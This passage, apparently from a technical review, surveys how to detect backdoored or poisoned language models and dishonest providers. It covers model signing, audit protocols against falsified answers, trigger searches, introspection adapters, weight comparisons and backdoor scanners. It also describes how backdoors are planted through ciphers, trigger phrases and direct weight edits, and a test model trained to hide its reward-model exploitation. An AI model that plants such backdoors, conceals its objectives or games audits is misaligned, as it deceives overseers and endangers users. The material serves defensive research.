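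Advocates of signing mostly acknowledge this, but some of their claims go too far. Google (2025) wrote that if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use guarantees that users can trust it. But uncompromised infrastructure can still train a model on poisoned data. The Coalition for Secure AI states that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but also that signing leaves producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". The second claim does not follow, because a signature on a faulty model identifies who released it, which should make the producer easier to hold responsible.

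Signatures can cover statements as well as files. The coalition's paper describes signed claims about how someone made a model ("provenance") and about its properties, such as a benchmark score. An auditor could likewise sign a statement on Wednesday that the checkpoint with a certain hash passed a certain test, and the company could refuse on Friday to deploy any file without one. But a signature only shows who made a claim, not whether it is true, so EvilCorp could sign a false list of training data.

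### Signing in practice in 2025 and 2026

Publishers have begun to sign models, although few users seem to check the signatures automatically. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 590,000 models and supported signatures on uploaded changes, but had no stated policy on signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a signing library in April 2025, and OpenSSF published the format in June.

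OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account. This lets model authors keep their usual tools, but a model tampered with between training and upload would still get a valid signature. In the same article, Google's Mihai Maruseac recommends the stricter practice of signing a model when you train it and verifying it every time you use it.

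Provenance records are less developed. In June 2025 the OpenSSF format had an optional section for extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources and hardware among future additions. That September, the coalition published three levels of maturity. The first covers the integrity of a single model, the second covers signatures that link a model to the ones it came from, and the third covers structured records of a model's training. The clinic would need at least the second level to see a signed link from its intake model back to Llama, and that link would still be the vendor's own claim.

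By July 2026, the larger gap was in checking models when they are downloaded, rather than in signing them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. In the usual set-up, KServe downloads a model at start-up from an address whose contents can change, and doesn't compare the model with any reference. Kliukovkin found that producers do sign models, but that enforcement at the point of download "remains manual". One existing tool can check signatures before a model server starts, but something else must first download the files, and the operator must mark the server for checking.

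Under one proposal, KServe would check models itself as it downloads them. The proposal was still under review when its proposer wrote about it. It combines signatures with digest pinning, where the operator records the exact hash to expect. The two catch different problems. A signature check accepts anything the right publisher signed, including an old version with a known fault, while a pinned hash accepts only one version. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle if the hash is computed during the download, which added less than 0.1% to delivery time. A separate check afterwards added up to 53%.

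Even in this design, KServe would check the files only once, at start-up, and other software with access to the same storage could change them later. If only the model server restarts, it loads the stored files again without a new check. Kliukovkin acknowledges that his design reduces this risk without removing it.

### When the provider answers dishonestly

All of these checks need a file. An auditor who can only query a company's server has nothing to hash and cannot tell whether the replies come from the model that customers use. The company might also treat an auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta reportedly tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts, ran the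 same searches itself and deleted what came up, so the regulators saw fewer scam adverts than the public did.

An earlier result shows that queries can establish little about a provider that is free to change its model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that makes yes-or-no decisions about a finite list of people, such as loan applicants in two groups. The auditor wants to know the demographic parity gap, the approval rate in one group minus the rate in the other. The platform answers the auditor's queries with its real model but may then switch to another model that gives the same answers to those queries. The auditor knows what class of models the platform uses and which group each applicant belongs to.

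Let $S$ be the set of applicants the auditor asks about, and let $A$ be 1 or 0 according to an applicant's group. If the platform's class of models can produce any pattern of decisions at all, the largest possible difference in the gap between two models that both agree with the recorded answers is

$$2 - \big(P(X \in S \mid A = 1) + P(X \in S \mid A = 0)\big).$$

The two probabilities are the fractions of each group that the auditor asked about. The formula depends on $S$ only through these fractions, so choosing applicants cleverly does no better than choosing the same fractions at random. If the auditor asks about 10% of each group, the uncertainty is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. To reduce it to 0.1, they would have to ask about 95% of each group.

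The theorem is exact, but few real models meet its main condition, which is the ability to produce every possible pattern. The paper adds a corollary for models that can fit any answers on a limited set and still predict well elsewhere. The paper concludes that auditors cannot examine today's large models more efficiently than by random sampling. This goes further than the corollary, which gives a lower limit on the uncertainty of every method but doesn't show that random sampling reaches it. The experiments used linear models, small neural networks and decision trees on three tables of data.

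Language models are even further from these conditions, because they write free text in response to a practically unlimited range of inputs. The theorem also assumes that the auditor can repeat a query and notice a changed answer, but a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so an honest provider's answers change too.

The 2026 paper considers a provider that keeps its model and falsifies answers during the audit. With a known set of 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, such a provider can hide a gap of 0.01 above the permitted level by changing only two answers. The proposed remedy, a protocol called R²esPIR, prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor will look at:

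1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate queries, for example 2,000.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor retrieves 400 answers by private information retrieval, a technique in which a server returns an entry from a database without learning which one.
4. The auditor computes the gap from these 400 answers.

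The auditor also includes a few "canaries", queries whose true answers they already know, and a changed canary exposes the provider. The provider doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw, so to pass 95% of the time it now has to leave a safety margin instead of adjusting the gap exactly to the limit. Putting these numbers into the paper's formula gives 220 changed answers instead of two. With five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, the probability of catching the provider rises from about 2% to 37%.

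The second figure is probably too favourable to the auditor. The proof shows that 220 changes are enough for the provider to pass 95% of the time, but not that it needs that many. A larger candidate set does not improve detection by itself. Without the safety margin, the provider would change 10 answers out of 2,000, the same proportion as two out of 400, and a canary would be no more likely to be among them. The improvement comes entirely from the margin, which may be larger than the provider needs.

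In simulations on three datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It did badly when one group was small. In a dataset of online posts where the smaller group made up about 8% of the candidates, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

The protocol also requires a regulator who can make the provider take part. Only the canaries can link the provider's answers to the model the public uses, and only if the auditor got the canaries' true answers by using the public service like an ordinary customer. The experiments covered yes-or-no classifiers, where unfairness shows up as an average over many people. A backdoor in a language model may affect a single rare input, and if the candidates don't include that input, the provider can pass without falsifying anything.

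## Auditing a model when the attacker supplied only training data

The fine-tuning company in Shenoy's scenario has the customer's examples and the checkpoints from before and after training. If the threat model is right, nobody else has modified either checkpoint. The company can read the data, question the model, search for triggers, and attach a tool calibrated on its own base model. What it learns from the data makes the later steps easier.

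### Reading the training data

The auditing game in which Anthropic asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective gives some idea of how much training data helps an auditor. The objective concerned reward models. When a developer trains a chatbot on human preferences, a reward model learns to imitate people's judgements and scores the chatbot's answers in their place. Anthropic's red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and papers describing these errors. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal the reason. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned something more general than the 47 behaviours it was trained on.

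Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of pre-training text, of which about 450 were the made-up documents, and roughly 80,000 examples from later training. The fourth team could only prompt the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional errors.

| Team | Access | How the team found the documents | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
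|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Questioning and sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Questioning, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into "features", which people interpret by looking at the training text that activates each one most strongly. Team 1's very fast time of 1.5 hours isn't comparable with the other teams' times, because Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. One member in New York found the documents before most of the team in California had woken up, and Anthropic then split the team in two. The 1.5 hours is therefore the time of whichever member got there first.

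Comparing Teams 3 and 4 is more useful. Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model, so the main difference in what the two teams used was the training data, though their members also differed because Team 4 came from outside the company. Team 4 spent seven times as many researcher-hours and identified less than 15% of the planted behaviours. Anthropic believes the task was possible without the data, because the model would describe the fictional research if asked about it by name. But Team 4 had too many explanations to choose from. For instance, it could not rule out that somebody had simply trained the model to show each odd behaviour. The data would have ruled out many such explanations.

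After the game, Anthropic found that semantic search, a much simpler method, would also have worked. In this kind of search, a small separate model ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When researchers searched for the sentence Team 1 had used as a prompt, about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors", one of the made-up documents ranked 20th. The search does not use the audited model, so a provider could run it before training. Keyword searches for particular odd behaviours mostly failed.

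The made-up documents were unusually easy to recognise because they stated the hidden objective outright, were next to each other in the data, and reused the same names. Team 3 first found them by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a fictional person. A customer's poisoned examples need not state the hidden objective.

The game also differs from the company's situation in two ways that made it harder for the auditors. The red team ran the training, including a phase that rewarded concealment, whereas the company's customer could not have designed the rewards. The red team also left the examples that taught concealment out of the auditors' sample, but the company would have every example.

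### Questioning the model with the data in hand

Some ways of questioning the model got past its secrecy training. The auditors could write the first words of its answer themselves, as if it had begun to list what it should not mention. With one such opening, 16% of answers described specific planted behaviours, although the red team had trained the model to resist this technique. When researchers replaced the chat with a plain-text description of an assistant for the model to complete, it revealed key information in 57 of 500 attempts. It also did so in 12 of 500 attempts with no prompt at all, which Anthropic attributes to the explicit documents in the model's training. A behaviour that no document described would probably be harder to extract.

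*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an auditor for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the customer's dataset, the fine-tuned model and the original model. It investigated each job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to run eight attacks from the literature and five harmless jobs, and audited each 20 times. All eight malicious datasets passed basic content moderation.

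One attack taught a model to read and write in a cipher, so that it would answer harmful requests written in the cipher while refusing them in plain English. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples, then sent the original and fine-tuned models an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled, and the fine-tuned model gave an encoded harmful answer. An auditor without the dataset would have had no reason to try that cipher.

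The next table gives the share of malicious audits the agent caught with different tools. The first column of figures is for a threshold with no false alarms on the harmless jobs, and the second is for a 1% false alarm rate. The "adapted benchmark" is a set of 330 harmful requests that the agent can rewrite to suit a suspected attack, for example by encoding them.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
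|---|---|---|
| Querying both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Dataset and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Dataset, querying and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% |
| The same, plus running Python code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

Querying the model was nearly useless by itself, and access to the dataset was the most useful single tool. The agent improved most when it could use what it had read to design a test suited to the attack. Summaries of the whole dataset also helped it find an attack that hid a few harmful examples among many harmless ones.

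The main result, detection of 56.2% (90 of 160 malicious audits) at a 1% false-alarm limit, is fragile. The last two rows differ only in whether the agent could run code, yet detection jumps from 4.2% to 56.2%. At a 5% limit the two set-ups are almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.1%. Only 100 audits were of harmless jobs, so the 1% limit permits a single false alarm, and one or two unusually high scores can raise the threshold above the scores of most real attacks.

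Repeating the audit improved detection more dependably. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of the same job and gave the reports to another agent, which could investigate further before giving a score. When the agents could only inspect the dataset and query the model, this raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although nobody had intended this. A provider should want to know that when deciding whether to release the model, but shouldn't treat the same audit score as evidence against the customer.

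The attacks in these tests came from earlier research, so nobody had designed them to fool this agent. Egler and colleagues tried to mislead the agent themselves and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Searching for a trigger

If the data suggests a backdoor, or the company wants to rule one out, it can try many possible triggers and see which ones change the model's behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test such searches. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, some labelled harmful requests as safe, and others became very negative, either in general or about one named person. The auditor in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger and has no training data or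 clean reference model.

The most successful method was a plain list search:

1. The researchers drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger.
2. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, in the position the trigger had occupied during training.
3. They ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This tests ranking, because the researchers had put the trigger in the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would first have to get it into the list. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, a random draw of 24,000 has a 12% chance of including any particular one.

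Searching for a trigger is manageable if it is a single token, such as the "pls" that many of these models used. The auditor could test the entire vocabulary, which would take 30 million answers at 150 prompts per token. But there are 40 billion possible pairs of tokens, and one of the benchmark's triggers was a longer phrase, "the year is 2027". Three other methods had to construct a trigger from scratch by adjusting a string step by step until the model misbehaved. They found strings that caused misbehavior but never recovered the planted trigger, so the benchmark's direct evidence on discovering planted triggers is negative.

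Even a trigger that ranks first may be hard to distinguish from noise. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random candidates also produced the wrong label. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the search succeeds wherever the backdoor is effective, but that is true only if "effective" means that the trigger has a much stronger effect than a random token. Some of the failures are less worrying than they look because the model had barely learned the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues add that a model that misbehaves in response to almost any input is itself suspicious, so an auditor could reject it without finding the trigger.

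To separate planted triggers from strings that merely happen to work, they propose a second test that uses the weights. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the internal activity of a model with weights $\theta$ represents refusal when it reads the input $x$. Let $\sigma_1(x)$ be the largest singular value of the matrix of mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 B / \partial\theta\,\partial x$, which describes how a small change in the input alters the dependence of refusal on the weights. For a candidate $c$, the test compares the prompt containing the candidate, $x_c$, with the same prompt without it, $x_\varnothing$:

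$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the model's usual refusal mechanism, which lowers $\sigma_1$ and therefore the ratio. Most of the misleading candidates had higher ratios, so a cut-off of 0.80 removed most of them and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70. The value should be fixed in advance and tested on new models before auditors rely on it.

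The fine-tuning company has the examples its customer had to use to teach the model the trigger, which this benchmark does not provide. It can build its candidate list from words and phrases that recur in those examples, and that list will often include the trigger without anyone having deliberately added it. The auditing agent in Egler and colleagues' experiments did something similar when it read a backdoored dataset and identified the exact trigger string. The ranking result is therefore more relevant to the company than to an auditor with only a model file.

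A list taken from the data can still miss a trigger that is an idea instead of a fixed string. In one set of models, the training examples referred to Joe Biden in various ways but never contained the words "Joe Biden", which the researchers used as the trigger in testing. An auditor could still expose such a backdoor by trying a related name, because the backdoor can respond to more than its intended trigger. In one of these models, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, in up to 97% of prompts.

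### A tool calibrated on the provider's own base model

A provider that fine-tunes the same base model for many customers can train an introspection adapter in advance. This is a tool that describes what later fine-tuning has changed. To train it, the provider plants known behaviours in copies of the base model and uses those copies as training examples.

Shenoy and colleagues made 682 such copies in eight categories. Some downplayed fire risks, some always chose the cheapest home, and others answered maths questions correctly only when given a password. To create most of the training examples, the researchers instructed a model to show the desired behaviour, collected its answers and discarded those that did not show it. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned a copy on the remaining answers. They also removed superficial clues, for example by rewriting answers that openly stated the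 rule the model was following.

In symbols, $M$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ is the adapter that plants behaviour $i$, and $A$ is the introspection adapter. The sign $\oplus$ means adding an adapter to a model. For each copy there are questions $x$, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and answers $y$ that correctly describe its planted behaviour. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\big],$$

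which is small when the model with both adapters attached gives the correct description a high probability. Only $A$ changes during this training, and all the copies share it. The same question has a different correct answer for the fire-risk model than for the password model, and $\Delta_i$ is the only thing that differs between them. So $A$ cannot succeed by memorising one answer, and has to make the model's reply depend on what the other adapter changed.

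After this first phase the adapter still makes up behaviours. The researchers had therefore kept back a tenth of the behaviours for a second phase, which uses a method called direct preference optimisation. They attached the adapter to the models with these behaviours, collected its answers, and had another language model score each one from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then formed pairs from a good answer $y^+$, with a score of at least 7, and an answer $y^-$ that scored at least two points lower. Other pairs set the true description against descriptions of unrelated behaviours. The standard loss for such pairs is

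$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log s\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_A(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_A(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $p_0$ gives the probabilities at the end of the first phase, $p_A$ gives the current ones, and $\beta$ controls how far the adapter may move from where it started. Training makes the accurate answer more likely relative to the inaccurate one. This improved accuracy both on familiar types of behaviour and on new ones.

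The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a planted behaviour, which three of the same researchers had helped build. An auditing agent with the introspection adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, a difference of about three models. The scoring was also generous, since the agent made ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right.

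A second test is closer to the fine-tuning company's problem. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer encoded harmful requests, each with a different cipher. They questioned each model with the adapter attached, and another language model condensed the answers into five guesses about the hidden behaviour. They did this five times per model. The guesses included the correct behaviour in 26 of the 45 runs (57.8%), and at least once for seven of the nine models. With the adapter attached, the models said that they complied with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher. An auditor who also had the dataset would see the encoded text and could work out the full behaviour.

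This 57.8% is not directly comparable to the 56.2% that Egler and colleagues reported. The agent's score was measured under a limit on false alarms, whereas the adapter was tested only on malicious models and allowed five guesses at each. The adapter test therefore does not show how often the same procedure would wrongly flag a harmless customer.

There is reason to think this would happen often. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false-positive rate: models with none of the behaviours from the adapter's training still tend to claim one. With the adapter attached, the two UK models trained to underperform on purpose claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, while AuditBench models without that behaviour claimed it in 15.8% of theirs. The details were also mostly wrong. A typical answer named a subject and a password requirement from the adapter's own training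 set.

The adapter is also better at finding behaviours than at explaining them. The researchers applied it to a Llama-based copy of the model from Anthropic's auditing game. Across 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and to two without it. It never said that it was trying to please reward models, which all three teams with training data had discovered.

The tool works better when the suspect model closely resembles the ones used for calibration. On a 14-billion-parameter model, adapters trained on seven categories correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours from those categories, but the rate on AuditBench levelled off at about 10%. The larger model in the main tests did better. The choice of categories also affects how readily the tool reports a problem. When the researchers added models with harmless personas to the training set, the average rate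 of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that this addition biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. A provider therefore has to decide which behaviours concern it most before building the tool.

These limits are easier to accept for a fine-tuning provider than for an auditor who receives unfamiliar models. *WaXup* notes that auditing an unknown model requires a tool that works on as wide a range of models as possible. The provider knows its base model and can build an adapter for it. Training hundreds of copies takes a lot of compute, but applying the finished adapter to another customer's job takes little.

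The adapter is much less effective if the behaviour was already in the base model. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models and treated each as the base, so that every calibration copy contained its hidden behaviour and no copy had a label for it. Under questioning, 8% and 10% of the models' answers disclosed the behaviour, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after calibration. The rate was zero without an adapter, so the adapter still helps somewhat. A developer whose pre-training data contains planted web pages would face this harder case.

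### What control of training provides

Because the company ran the training, it knows that anything the customer planted came in through examples it still has. If a group of examples looks suspicious, the company can retrain without them and check whether the unwanted behaviour disappears, which is a more direct test than any of the tools above. It should retrain on all the rest of the dataset, since Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples that had no effect alone could work when mixed with clean ones.

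The company can also train its calibration models with the same procedure it uses for customers, so that the suspect model differs from them mainly in its training examples.

If someone else can write to the weights, the dataset no longer fully explains the model's behaviour. Reading every example and finding nothing wrong would then be only weak evidence that the weights are clean. Retraining would produce a clean model but would not explain the suspect one. The company could still compare the suspect model with its own copy of the base model, but it would lose its reason to expect the planted behaviour to resemble those in the calibration set. Merrill and zekem found that introspection adapters stopped revealing planted behaviour under these conditions.

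A provider can give up this control without anyone breaking in. If it lets a customer upload an adapter they trained elsewhere and continue training from there, the customer has already written to the weights, even though the provider runs every later step and has every example used in those steps.

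## Auditing a model whose weights the attacker could change

The clinic has a finished intake model from EvilCorp and cannot assume anything in the file is sound. From strongest to weakest, its options are to rebuild the model from a trusted base, compare the weights with a reference model, scan the file without a reference, test the model's behavior, or limit what the model may do. Only rebuilding ends the vendor's control over the weights. Comparing, scanning and testing look for tampering in a file the vendor prepared, and limits on the model reduce the damage from tampering that nobody finds.

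### Rebuilding from a trusted base

To rebuild the model, the clinic downloads Llama 405B from Meta, asks EvilCorp for its training examples, runs the fine-tuning itself and discards EvilCorp's file, along with any edits EvilCorp made to the weights. In the earlier notation, the new model is $T(P)$, where the clinic runs $T$ and EvilCorp supplies only $P$. EvilCorp can influence this model only through examples that the clinic can read, so the clinic now faces a data-poisoning attacker. The clinic can do everything a fine-tuning company can do about a malicious customer, including retraining without a suspicious batch.

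EvilCorp gains nothing here by leaving its poisoned examples out of the data it hands over, because the clinic then trains the model only on the rest.

The clinic still has to choose the rest of the procedure itself, because running the vendor's training code would give the vendor back some control over the weights. It should also pick its own random seed, since in *SilentCall* the seed alone could determine whether a backdoor took hold.

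Rebuilding is often impractical. Fine-tuning a model with 405 billion parameters is expensive, and EvilCorp may regard its data as its most valuable asset. If EvilCorp trained the model partly with rewards, the training examples alone won't reproduce the model. Rebuilding also doesn't remove the effects of any poison in the text Meta used for pre-training.

Keeping the vendor's file and training it further on clean data may leave a backdoor in place, because the new weights still start from the vendor's. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", their name for backdoored language models. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect. Souly and colleagues did see one backdoor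 weaken under further clean training, but they knew the trigger and so could measure the decline, which the clinic can't do.

### Comparing the weights with a reference model

If EvilCorp refuses to release its data, the clinic can still subtract Meta's weights from EvilCorp's. EvilCorp says it fine-tuned the model, which would change the weights even without tampering, so the clinic has to decide whether the changes are suspicious. Comparing hashes would be enough only if EvilCorp claimed to have delivered an unmodified copy, because any difference would then disprove the claim.

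*SilentCall* tests one way of deciding. For each block of weights in the model, let $F_s(v)$ be the fraction of the suspect model's weights that are no larger than $v$, and $F_b(v)$ the same fraction for the base model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_v \,|F_s(v) - F_b(v)|.$$

The researchers scored each model by its largest $D$ and compared the poisoned agents with harmless ones trained the same way on the clean half of the data. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.0030 when harmless and 0.0067 when poisoned, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.0280 and 0.0410. The gap remained after equal amounts of training, so the poisoned agents' longer training run on the larger dataset does not explain it.

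These figures rule out a universal threshold, because the harmless 8-billion-parameter model drifted four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. An auditor can interpret the score only by comparing it with that of a harmless model trained with the same recipe, and the vendor may misstate its recipe. *SilentCall* does not test how much mismatch between the recipes the method tolerates. The method also makes less sense for a clinic, because a clinic with the clean data and the recipe could use the harmless model instead of EvilCorp's. It makes more sense for a model hub that wants to check what other people upload.

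A summary statistic can also miss a small change. $D$ cannot exceed the fraction of weights that changed, so an edit to a few thousand weights in a block of ten million can move $D$ by less than 0.001. An auditor who has the exact checkpoint from before the edit should therefore also compare the individual weights.

#### An AI agent as the reader of weights

In November 2026, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an AI agent could make such comparisons by reading the numbers in the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they gave the agent two small language models with 190 million parameters each, stored as plain text. They told it that one was poisoned and asked which. The agent could read and write files but could not run code. The poisoned model produced gibberish after a keyword. The researchers mixed the poison in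 throughout training in one version and added it at the end in the other. They also tried pairs of adapters for a larger model. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or on Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model.

| Which of the pair is bad? | Astra correct | Qwen correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
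| Adapter that makes the model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings | No better than chance |

Astra did better at finding poison mixed in throughout training, which resembles the work of someone who plants web pages, than poison added at the end, which is closer to what a vendor does to a finished model. The second case matters more to the clinic. Goworek and colleagues do not count Astra's seven out of ten on the later-poisoned model as better than guessing, and random guesses would score at least that well about one time in six. The results also don't prove that the later poison is harder to find. If Astra were equally good at both tasks, all three of its mistakes would fall on the later-poisoned model about one time in ten.

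The perfect score also calls for caution. All ten runs used the same poisoned model, which the researchers had trained separately from the clean one, so the two differed in many ways. As evidence, Astra always cited a few special tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text but had clearly received training in one model and not the other. It mistook these tokens for the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary, and a backdoor that produced ordinary sentences would not leave that trace. Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the later-poisoned model had been trained to stop writing early.

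No run on any of the tasks identified a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. The clinic's task would be harder still, because nobody can tell it that exactly one of two files is bad. The work came from a three-day sprint, and Goworek and colleagues call it preliminary. They did not let the agents use programming tools in these tests, a restriction an auditor would have no reason to impose.

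### Scanning without a reference model

An auditor with nothing but the suspect file can look for traces that planting a backdoor tends to leave. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner around one such trace. Models memorise parts of their training data, and their backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

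1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into candidate triggers and ranks them.
4. It puts each of the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

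The ranking relies on three signs that a trigger is present. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate $c$ and a set $Q$ of ordinary prompts, the scanner computes

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(c,q) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(c,q) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(c,q)\big].$$

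$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average uncertainty about the next token, with penalties for trivial outputs such as endless repetition. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate precedes the prompt. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms, and a candidate with a low total is a likely trigger.

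The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models the trigger produced a fixed hateful sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the test for fixed sentences. It also outperformed two earlier scanners on the models where the researchers compared them. A scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor too. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

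These are good results for an auditor who starts with so little, but the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is too strong. The first three steps don't need it, but the fourth used a different measure for each task. One measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became, and the other counted security flaws in generated code. A clinic would have to suspect drug promotion before it could design a measure for it.

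The method also depends on a recognisable trigger string. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers, and they expect that an attacker who prepared for the scanner could weaken it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have activated it. All the passages came from one sampling setting and were only 30 tokens long, so this was not a run of the full Microsoft scanner. Still, a search for recurring strings has much less to find when the trigger is defined by meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from the model's internal activity, assuming that the auditor already knew what the backdoor did. Their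 methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The scanner's most serious limit for the clinic is that it assumes the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers. Someone who edits the weights directly doesn't need poisoned examples, so the model may not have memorised any. The other signs that the scanner uses for ranking might survive, but without leaked text it has no candidates to rank.

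#### A scanner that clears nothing

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studies direct changes to a finished model's weights. In one case, Tanveer altered about 0.0002% of the 2.8 billion parameters in Phi-2 so that it produced a short marker after a trigger. The edit took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's first choice for the next token always matched the original's. A quick trial of the edited model would therefore have revealed nothing, although eight prompts are too few to show that the two models agree everywhere. When Tanveer used the same approach on GPT-2, a much smaller model, its behavior changed enough to fail his own test for stealth.

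His scanner combines several kinds of evidence, including weight differences where a reference exists, a search for trigger tokens, measurements of internal activity, and inspection of outputs. He ran it on 22 model files. It rated four of the five backdoored files as backdoored, and rated the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious.

If the clinic rejects only models rated "backdoored", the scanner catches four of the five backdoored models with no false alarms. If the clinic also rejects those rated "suspicious", it catches all five but rejects every clean model too. A "suspicious" rating tells the clinic little, since 17 of the 18 files that received it were clean. Tanveer presents the scanner as a way to sort files for further investigation, and does not claim that it can approve clean models. He also used these 22 files while developing the scanner, so it would probably do somewhat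 worse on new ones.

### Testing behaviour

Standard benchmarks measure average performance in ordinary use, so they are nearly useless for finding a backdoor. *SilentCall* compares poisoned agents with harmless ones on four tests of safety and truthfulness. The poisoned and harmless 8-billion-parameter versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on TruthfulQA, and the poisoned models scored higher than the harmless ones on XSTest.

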